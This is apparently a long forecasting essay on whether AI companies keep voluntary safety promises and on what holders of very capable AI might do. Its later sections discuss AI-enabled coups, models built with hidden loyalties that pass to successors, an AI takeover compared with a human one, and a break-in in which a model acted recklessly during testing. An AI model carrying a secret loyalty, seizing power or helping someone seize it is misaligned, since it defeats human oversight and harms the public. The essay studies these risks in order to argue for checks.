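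Ten days later Anthropic gave six METR staff offices, equipment and access much like that of its own risk assessors. Customer data, legally privileged information and the design of its models remain off limits. Reuters reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that the terms for Anthropic's other evaluators are tighter. Those in the lowest of three tiers, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's approval to publish. So Anthropic has kept the promise for one evaluator and not yet for the rest. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that, in the same month as Amodei's pledge, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing.

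Terms for outside testing have improved since early summer, when METR (2026) needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal teams to publish its tests of GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What evaluators could see | Who decides what they publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR tests GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, including its raw reasoning | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August | Internal code, documents and some staff | Evaluators published a summary. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not reveal the redactions |
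| METR at Anthropic, from October | About what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | METR, apart from narrow redactions that it can question in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and staff | Apollo, apart from redactions whose effect it can explain |

On 12 September Altman promised employee-level access, and on 16 November OpenAI announced four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its people will spend four months inside OpenAI, looking for signs that models try to subvert attempts to control them. OpenAI can't remove a finding just because it is unfavourable.

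That is a serious arrangement, but it isn't employee-level access. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), published by Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, points out that OpenAI can choose which staff the assessors speak to. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the programme much more restrictive than the pledge. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, welcomes the assessments but notes that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, ostensibly for sharing information improperly with outside collaborators, made similar criticisms. They have a grievance, but they also saw the negotiations or the earlier review first-hand.

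OpenAI says it set up the programme because public reports from independent assessors can show people how it manages risk. It also says the assessments help to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a 2026 agreement between AI companies and the American government, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. That may be true, but it leaves out Altman's stronger promise. OpenAI has not kept that promise so far, though ten weeks is too short to call it broken. Fear of leaks explains some of the limits, but it is harder to see why that fear would stop assessors from checking whether the company follows its own rules.

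### What the graders found

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored companies on the 2023 promises, which covered areas such as outside testing and security. OpenAI got 83 per cent, and Apple, which signed a year after the first companies, got 13. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, each got at least 60. The scores rest on public information, so a company that kept a promise quietly looks the same as one that broke it. The promises were often vaguely worded, and nobody had set up a way to monitor what companies did.

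In Seoul in May 2024, twenty companies promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025. Eight still hadn't by that November, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The other twelve (60 per cent), including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, had published one.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored 12 of the frameworks against 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and the commitments were often too vague to tell whether a company had kept them. The companies at Seoul had also promised not to develop a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. A company that sets its own thresholds and tests its own models against them will seldom have to admit exceeding one.

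### What employees expect

Employees see decisions that outsiders don't. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. Mills reported that many employees no longer believed the strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Researchers and employees who understood what a release would mean told Mills they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and several thought executives had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

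These fears are forecasts, not evidence of broken promises, and worried people may be more willing to talk to a reporter. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even when that was costly, and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. The delay is better evidence than the statement about what it might do. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that Amodei made a similar argument in October, listing costly things Anthropic had already done, such as delaying a powerful model called Mythos, supporting export controls and refusing to sell to companies based in China. These actions don't settle whether Anthropic will keep its promises, but they are evidence against the idea that it always puts money first.

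### Why the reasons are hard to separate

Between 2023 and 2026 the companies grew richer and more influential, competition became fiercer, and the models kept surprising the people who built them. Power, competition or new information could therefore explain a promise dropped during those years. The companies' own explanations don't help much, because a company that had changed its mind about what it owed the public would also prefer to blame its rivals.

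A better test is whether companies keep a promise once their rivals have made it too, as they should if competition is the only obstacle. In September 2026 Altman matched Amodei's pledge on evaluators within days, which suggests that competition can also raise standards. Both companies then bargained over what evaluators could publish. They still had trade secrets to protect from each other, so the bargaining doesn't prove that power was the reason, but competition over safety standards can't fully explain it.

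Another test is to compare promises that somebody can enforce with promises that nobody can. The attorneys general helped preserve some of OpenAI's non-profit control, while nobody outside Google or Anthropic could make those companies keep their promises. This fits the evidence from mayors and diplomats that enforcement matters a great deal. Some voluntary promises now overlap with legal duties in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) covered those duties in a separate document in May. If companies keep the legally required parts and loosen the voluntary ones over the next few years, the loss of checks will look like a better explanation for the changes than new facts.

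### Compared with political parties

Political scientists have studied election promises for decades by listing every testable promise in a party's manifesto and checking what the government did. François Pétry and Benoît Collette reviewed this research in 2009 and found that parties kept 67 per cent of their promises on average, far more than most voters think. Studies differ in how they count partly kept promises.

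Robert Thomson, Terry Royed, Elin Naurin and colleagues compared more than 20,000 promises from 57 election campaigns in 12 countries in *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (2017). Parties that governed alone kept the most promises. In coalitions, a party was more likely to keep a promise if it held the post of prime minister or if a partner had promised something similar. So parties with more power kept their word more often, presumably because fewer people could stop them.

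This makes the comparison less flattering to AI companies. Google needed nobody's agreement to go on refusing to build weapons, whereas a party may fail to build a hospital because its coalition partners vote against it. On the other hand, an election promise has to last only a few years, while a company's promise is usually open-ended. Opposition parties and journalists also check manifestos much more thoroughly than anyone checks AI companies' policies.

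### A baseline

Promises to hold back need a different baseline from promises to do something. The first four promises on the list commit a company to hold back or to stay under somebody's control, and the useful measure is how long each one lasted.

| Promise | Years in force up to December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: non-profit control | 7.7 | Weakened but still in force |
| Google: no weapons | 6.7 | Withdrawn |
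| Anthropic: pause training | 2.4 | Withdrawn |
| OpenAI: release limit | 1.3 | Loosened |

That makes three failures in about 18 years of promises, or 0.166 a year. If the risk is constant, the chance that a company withdraws or loosens such a promise within t years is

1 − e^(−0.166t)

This gives a 15 per cent chance of a broken promise within one year and 39 per cent within three. Because there were only three failures, the 80 per cent range for three years is wide, at about 17 to 67 per cent. Over four years the central estimate is 49 per cent. Political parties break a third of their election promises, but the range is wide enough that companies might be no worse.

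The list probably makes the companies look worse than they are, because a promise that a company keeps seldom becomes famous. If the list omits four promises that have lasted as long on average without failing, the three-year figure falls to 22 per cent. Counting the dilution of OpenAI's non-profit control as a fourth failure would raise it to about 51 per cent. All three failures came between February 2025 and February 2026, so the risk of failure may not be constant, and a single period of competitive pressure may explain them all.

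Companies are better at keeping promises to do something that outsiders can check. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have made seven such promises, including the Seoul promise to publish a framework, and have kept six if Anthropic's access for METR counts. The 80 per cent range for the rate at which they keep these promises is about 55 to 98 per cent, and four of the seven are less than a year old. For the wider group of companies that signed at Seoul, 60 per cent is a better starting point.

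These figures already reflect the power that the companies and their leaders hold, so a forecaster should adjust them only for what is new in a case, such as much higher stakes or the loss of a check that applied to the earlier promises. The figures are least reliable when a company must choose between keeping a promise and gaining a lead that rivals could never close, because none of these companies has yet faced that choice.

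## What would people who control very capable AI do with it?

A company with a lead that its rivals could never close might also depend on far fewer people who could refuse its orders. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that even dictators have always needed soldiers to fight for them, officials to carry out their policies and workers to keep the economy running. If AI could do all that work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone's agreement.

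### Replacing the people who can refuse

Suppose a general planning a coup needs ten units to obey him, and each commander has a 30 per cent chance of refusing. If the commanders decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is 0.7¹⁰, about 3 per cent. If a single AI system controls all ten units and has the same 30 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that they all obey is 70 per cent, because there is only one decision.

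Real commanders watch what the others do, so their decisions aren't independent. Davidson and colleagues think mature democracies rarely have coups because soldiers are loyal to their institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. A coup doesn't need the whole army, and some have succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening.

Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could help someone seize power:

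- Open loyalty. A president or general insists that military AI obey his orders, and nobody settles what it should do when those orders are illegal.
- Secret loyalty. The head of an AI company has AI researchers build a hidden loyalty to him into the next model, which passes it on to its successors, until armies and ministries are using models that answer to him.
- Exclusive access. A few people control AI that is much better than anyone else's at hacking, weapons design and strategy.

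All three need AI far more capable than the systems of early 2025, and the first two also need governments or armies to use it widely. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that President Trump told military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and ordered the Pentagon to update its policy on autonomous weapons within 90 days. But nobody has yet attempted such a coup, so the argument rests on reasoning about what rulers need.

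Ordinary people could also lose influence without anyone plotting against them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that as AI replaces human work, people have less influence over states and the economy. A government that doesn't depend on its citizens' labour or taxes has less reason to please them, like a ruler who lives on oil revenue.

A forecaster can treat all this as a loss of checks on the leader. The restaurant manager takes the money when G > c + qL, and a leader whose staff are all obedient AI systems is less likely to be caught (q) and has less to lose if he is (L). His conscience (c) is then nearly all that restrains him.

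### Keeping a costly promise while ahead

Amodei has made some promises that would reduce Anthropic's lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed principles for AI laws and described steps Anthropic was taking voluntarily. The company has put off the main training run of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. It is also trying a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model for research on making the next one more capable, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

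Suppose the head of a company three months ahead of its rivals promises to observe such a wait. If rivals don't wait, a 14-day wait would use up at most about a sixth of the lead, and a wait of 60 to 90 days could use up most or all of it. The forecast is the chance that he breaks the promise within three years.

The baseline comes from AI companies' record on promises to hold back, which gives a 39 per cent chance that a promise is broken within three years (-0.45 in log odds). That record already reflects how company heads are selected and the power they hold, so only two adjustments to the baseline remain.

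The first adjustment is for the larger prize. Having more options added 0.81 to the log odds of harmful choices in Bendahan and colleagues' first experiment, and halving that because real decisions differ from laboratory ones gives about 0.4. The second adjustment lowers the risk, because companies have mostly blamed competition for dropping their promises and a leader feels less of it. If competition caused half of those broken promises and the leader faced none, the three-year risk would fall from 39 to 22 per cent, a change of about -0.8 in the log odds. A company only three months ahead still has to worry about its rivals, so half of that, -0.4, is more reasonable. The two adjustments cancel out, so the estimate stays at 39 per cent.

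The forecaster can also use Anthropic's delayed training run as evidence of whether it will keep its word. If companies that will keep their word are one and a half times as likely to accept such a delay as companies that won't, the chance of a broken promise falls from 39 to 30 per cent. A larger reduction isn't justified, because better security also protects Anthropic's own trade secrets and its record is mixed. thezvi observes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when it is against its interests and sometimes doesn't.

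So the chance that Anthropic keeps such a promise for three years is about 70 per cent. In log odds, the baseline is uncertain by about 1.15 either way, and an uncertainty of 0.7 seems reasonable for the shifts. Together these give a range of roughly 38 to 90 per cent.

A promise that depends on the leader's own judgement deserves a lower figure, because he can fail to act without breaking it. Amodei also wrote that he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him. Suppose evidence emerged that it was not possible, clear enough to persuade an informed outsider. If there were an even chance that it persuaded Amodei too, and a 70 per cent chance that he then kept his word, the chance of the company stopping would be only 35 per cent.

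### Accepting oversight with a decisive lead

Letting evaluators inspect is much easier than giving someone else a veto. Here "oversight" means that an outside body can stop the leader from training or using a model, and a "decisive" lead is one that rivals couldn't close.

Company heads say they want some oversight. Altman, Amodei, Elon Musk and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with Trump in September 2026. But AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that its measures are mostly voluntary and that it is unclear how much oversight the companies would accept. Amodei now says that authorities should be able to block a model's training, release or internal use. Six weeks earlier, Politico had published a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating among lawmakers. Hashim's *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety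 first’ approach* (2026) judged the draft much weaker than a bill already before Congress, and said it might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Perhaps the criticism changed Anthropic's position, or perhaps it is easier to support strong oversight in an essay than in a bill. A forecaster should give more weight to the draft because it could have become law.

The promise record is again the best baseline, because this is a promise to accept limits. With a decisive lead, the two earlier shifts both double and still cancel out, but there are two new ones. First, leaders who accept limits may be less likely to win such a lead. If they are 20 per cent less likely, the odds of refusal rise by a factor of 1.25, or about 0.2 in log odds. Second, the leader has escaped most of his remaining checks. Estimates of the effect of losing checks range from 0.2 in log odds for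 Brazilian audits to 3.9 for New York parking enforcement, and the geometric mean of those two figures is about 0.9.

| Step | Breaks a costly promise, three months ahead | Refuses oversight, decisive lead |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline from companies' promises | -0.45 | -0.45 |
| More to gain | +0.4 | +0.8 |
| Less competition | -0.4 | -0.8 |
| Cautious leaders less likely to get there | 0 | +0.2 |
| Lost checks | 0 | +0.9 |
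| Total in log odds | -0.45 | +0.65 |
| Probability | 39% | 66% |

The chance that he accepts oversight is therefore about one in three. The shifts are now much less certain, perhaps by 1.5 either side, so the range is about 7 to 78 per cent. Most of that width comes from the lost checks, and a forecaster who knows which checks remain can narrow it. If a law already required oversight and the government could still enforce it, the 0.9 shift would disappear and his chance of accepting would rise to about 56 per cent.

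### The argument that secure power improves people

Both forecasts treat a growing lead as worrying or, at best, neutral. Herd (2026), in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argues that complete and secure power would make most people better. ASI is artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Herd imagines an ASI that has no rivals and obeys one person.

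The argument begins with ordinary human nature. Herd thinks that nearly everyone feels more goodwill than ill will towards others, and that how people behave depends heavily on their circumstances. People at the top are somewhat worse than average but rarely sadistic. What made rulers cruel was their situation, in four ways:

- Competition. Rulers had rivals, and ruthless ones often won.
- Fear. A ruler who lost power might see himself and his family tortured or killed.
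- Need. Russian nobles lived off their serfs' labour, and some of the worst abuses came when a noble faced ruin. Leopold II wanted the Congo's rubber.
- Bad information. A Soviet regional party chief told Khrushchev that he could triple meat production, then slaughtered so many animals that production collapsed. Herd thinks that mismanaged famines have killed far more people than malice.

An ASI would remove all four. The ruler would have no rivals, no reason to fear a revolt and no use for anyone's labour. Making everybody rich would cost him almost nothing, and Herd suggests that one person can enjoy only so many galaxies alone. He could also get an honest answer to any question.

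Herd also expects people to change over decades or centuries, and thinks they grow roughly by hearing criticism when they are safe and have honest advice. The ruler wouldn't enjoy being called a tyrant, but he would probably ask his ASI whether his critics had a point. The ASI would flatter him only if he told it to, and Herd thinks he would remember giving that order, which makes it different from ordinary self-deception.

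Herd puts the chance of good to very good outcomes at 90 to 99 per cent, and the chance of a very bad outcome under a truly cruel ruler at 1 to 10 per cent. Herd doesn't call this safe, and would rather nobody built such AI until people had better plans. Herd thinks a small cooperative group would be safer than one person, but that giving many people AI that can invent weapons and improve itself would be worse, since the most vicious user could strike first.

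### The case against

The critic who debated this question with Herd draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. Subjects have usually fared worse when their rulers had more power over them and were less accountable. The critic thinks this explains the contrast between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo. A ruler who needs nothing from people also doesn't have to treat them well. The early United States didn't need Native Americans' labour, and it took their land. An overlord with plenty to spare might prefer to spend it on new creatures he liked better than us.

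The critic also worries that a ruler's values would drift. Rulers want advisers who agree with them, so they will choose an AI that does. A ruler who hears only agreement may come to see himself as more important and other people as less real. A well-meaning ruler with a strong ideology could impose it on everyone. If there were several rulers, those who spent least on ordinary people would probably win.

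The critic thinks that if AI is spread widely, defences will improve along with weapons. Somebody else's AI could find a cure for a virus made in a basement, and police drones could shoot down an assassin's drone. Herd replies that defence would have to win in every field, because a single weapon that beats all defences would be enough. This is a strong argument against giving everyone unlimited AI, but a much weaker one against sharing control among several governments, companies and courts, which is closer to what most proposals for checks involve.

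Other readers disputed the idea that the ruler would improve with time. They argued that moral progress often comes from discomfort, and that someone with unlimited entertainment has little reason to seek discomfort. One asked what would become of a three-year-old who got everything he asked for and never had to grow up. Herd replies that the ruler's values don't need to improve, because someone who even slightly prefers people being happy to people suffering could just tell the ASI to make their lives better.

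The time argument has a simple mathematical weakness. Suppose that each year there is a chance a that the ruler asks for honest advice and permanently changes for the better, and a chance b that he does something that permanently closes his mind, such as ordering the ASI never to contradict him. If both chances are small, the probability that the good change comes first is

a / (a + b)

If a is 2 per cent and b is 1 per cent, that is 67 per cent, whether he rules for a century or a million years. More time makes it more certain that one of the two happens, but doesn't make the good one more likely.

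A commenter on Herd's post called his argument wishful thinking. The commenter argued that good people don't hurt others even when they would gain from it, so evidence that tyrants hurt people for gain shows only that they were ordinary bad people. Herd replied that a ruler in this position would have nothing left to gain. The disagreement is therefore about G. An ASI can make extra money worthless to him, but he might still care a great deal about admiration, revenge and the victory of his ideology.

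### What the evidence says about each side

The findings on insecurity support Herd's view. Leaders who risked removal by force were more likely to start conflicts, and Olson's bandit takes less when he expects to stay. Competent advice would also help. Ottinger and Voigtländer found that a king's ability made a large difference to his country when his power had few limits, and an ASI could make up for a ruler's lack of ability. The studies of wealth also give Herd a little support, since richer people helped slightly more, especially when helping cost something.

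Other results are harder for Herd to explain. The diplomats in New York had immunity, no rivals to beat and only a convenient parking space to gain, yet many of them parked illegally, and did so more often the longer they stayed. Security didn't make them all considerate, and how they behaved depended partly on the norms they arrived with. Lottery winners, who became more secure by luck, grew less egalitarian.

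The selection of who gains power matters more if the ruler's own character decides everything. Anyone who became the sole master of an ASI would have sought that position, and the competition that Herd blames for making rulers worse would come just before the ruler became perfectly secure. Herd expects rulers to recover from that damage, but no study has followed a tyrant who kept his power and was permanently safe.

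The evidence is mixed on whether AI advisers would protect powerful people from flattery. In several studies, people with power took less advice, which suggests that some of them wouldn't ask an AI for it. But much of the damage in real governments comes from frightened advisers, and an AI needn't be frightened. Whether it tells the truth depends on its training, which the ruler or his company would control. Herd admits that today's models flatter their users. The historical examples also deserve some caution, because Herd's knowledge of Russian serfdom came entirely from asking AI models.

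### One person beyond challenge

The third forecast is the chance that someone with unchallengeable control uses it for others' good, meaning that most people end up free and living well by their own judgement. No baseline exists, because nobody has held such power. The forecast starts from the middle of Herd's own range, which gives the optimistic case full weight. That is a 95 per cent chance of a good outcome and a 5 per cent chance of a bad one, or -2.94 in log odds.

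That figure already includes the benefits of security, so what remains is whatever Herd may have underestimated:

- Selection, if the person seized power. If 30 per cent of such people were extremely callous, compared with 6 per cent of ordinary leaders, the shift would be about 0.8.
- Lost checks, at 0.9, as for the leader with a decisive lead. Herd would put this at zero.
- Flattery and drift, at 0.5, the modest shift used for the mayor, and more of a guess here.

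-2.94 + 0.8 + 0.9 + 0.5 = -0.74

This gives a 32 per cent chance of a bad outcome. The chance is 18 per cent for someone who came to control an ASI lawfully, which is the estimate without the shift for selection.

The range around each estimate matters more than the estimate itself. Herd's own estimate spans about 1.2 either side in log odds, and the shifts could be wrong by 2 or more, since no study has observed people with unlimited power. The chance of a good outcome is therefore anywhere from 17 to 96 per cent for someone who seized control, with an average of about 62, and from 31 to 98 per cent for someone who gained it lawfully, with an average of about 73. Nobody has measured anything that would justify a forecast of 95 per cent or 5 per cent.

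Even the better average would be a terrible bet if the result were permanent. A town can replace a bad mayor, but no one could ever correct a mistake about this person.

### Would an AI in charge be worse?

Someone might seize power because they believed that an AI would do so otherwise. Davidson compares the two outcomes in Forethought's essay on human takeover, which he calls a rough research note, and leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

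He gives several reasons. Evolution often rewarded people for selfishness, whereas developers can reward AI for being kind. They can also monitor an AI's behaviour, and to some extent its thinking, far more closely than anyone can monitor a person's. People sometimes hurt others out of revenge or sadism, which seems less likely in an AI. A very capable AI would also make fewer disastrous mistakes.

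He accepts that a takeover would be evidence against the AI, since it would show that its training had failed. But the training might have failed only to make the AI obedient, and the AI might still have decent values. He also concedes one of Herd's main points, that a human ruler might behave better once his power was secure and he had less to gain from hurting people.

How strongly a takeover indicates bad values depends on how much more likely those with bad values are to seize power. Suppose that 80 per cent of AIs and 80 per cent of people have decent values. If AIs with bad values are four times as likely as the rest to seize power, half of the AIs that seize it are decent. If people with bad values are ten times as likely, only 29 per cent of the human rulers have decent values. Nobody knows either ratio, and swapping them would make the human rulers more likely to be decent than the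 AI ones.

The essay dates from January 2025, and its description of AI models as really nice and ethical has looked out of date since the Hugging Face break-in. Davidson had warned that training on automated tasks might make models less kind, and a model can be polite in conversation but reckless when carrying out tasks. According to a comment on Forethought's essay, several researchers had considered the question before Davidson and concluded that human takeover was probably better on average. The comparison is too uncertain to justify anyone seizing power, especially when the person making it would gain.

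### Which checks would matter most

Checks on power have to work before someone gains control, because no check can restrain a person who is already beyond challenge. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone seizes such control, and a 38 per cent chance that they then use it badly, which is the average for people who seize it. The combined risk is 3.8 per cent. Replacing that person with someone as trustworthy as a lawful holder would cut the risk to 2.7 per cent, while a check that stopped four in five attempts would cut it to 0.8 per cent.

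One such check would be a company rule that its AI must refuse to help anyone seize power, including the company's own chief executive. Davidson and colleagues recommend writing this rule into the documents that set out how a model should behave, and having AI systems refuse to build secret loyalties into other models. The rule also needs outside audits of the models, their training data and their training code, and security that even senior executives can't bypass. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* adds that companies should restrict and monitor access to "helpful-only" models, which follow any instruction. A chief executive with private access to one of these models could get around the rule.

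Armies could also buy AI from several suppliers. If a coup needed three separate systems to obey, and each had a 5 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all three obeyed would be about 1 in 8,000. But if one developer had put the same secret loyalty into all three, they could be almost certain to obey. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. They still expect the safeguards to help, because a leader may consider a coup only if he sees a clear opportunity.

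OpenAI makes a broader promise in *Built for broad benefit*, where it says it wants to empower people widely and "not see power concentrated among a few companies, governments, or individuals". It gives no test for this goal, so an outsider couldn't tell when OpenAI had broken the promise. A published rule about what its models must refuse would be more useful to a forecaster.

For the second forecast, the most useful check is a law that takes effect before anyone has a decisive lead. As of early December 2026 Congress had passed none of these bills:

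| Bill | Main power | Main weakness for these forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (outline and draft) | Government evaluators inside companies, and power to block models | Most measures start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Companies need approval to release an advanced model | The licence is for release, while a coup could use a model that nobody released |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations assess companies, and the government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
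| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Covers only systems offered to others |

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the first three bills. It would have the government test models before companies use them internally, and would let the government limit how fast their capabilities grow. Those powers apply most directly to a leader with exclusive access. The Kill Switch Act barely applies to such a leader. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing, although the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the bill began in a test of a model OpenAI hadn't released.

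The timing of rules may matter as much as their strength. Wiblin, in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, thinks AI could begin doing essentially all the work of building its successors as early as the summer of 2027. If he is right, rules that start 18 months after a bill passes would come too late, though the SAFE AI Act's emergency power to halt a model would start almost at once.

Passing any of them will be hard. Democrats take control of Congress in January with at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if everyone voted, they would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump has called the idea that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax", as WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated,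 what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports. California may move first. Its governor has recommended emergency shutdown orders, independent evaluators and limits on how much computing power companies can use for AI research done by AI, but the legislature hasn't yet acted.

These laws would also give power to whoever enforces them. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw two models from the public, then lifted them by the end of the month. A president who could shut down any AI company could use that power to protect the public, or to favour a company that had promised him its loyalty. Davidson and colleagues count heads of state among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup, so the power to stop a model needs checks as well. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*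 (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the SAFE AI Act's emergency authority as targeted at serious and immediate dangers, with due process for companies. It would matter more whether a court could quickly overturn a shutdown order and whether Congress would see the evidence behind it.
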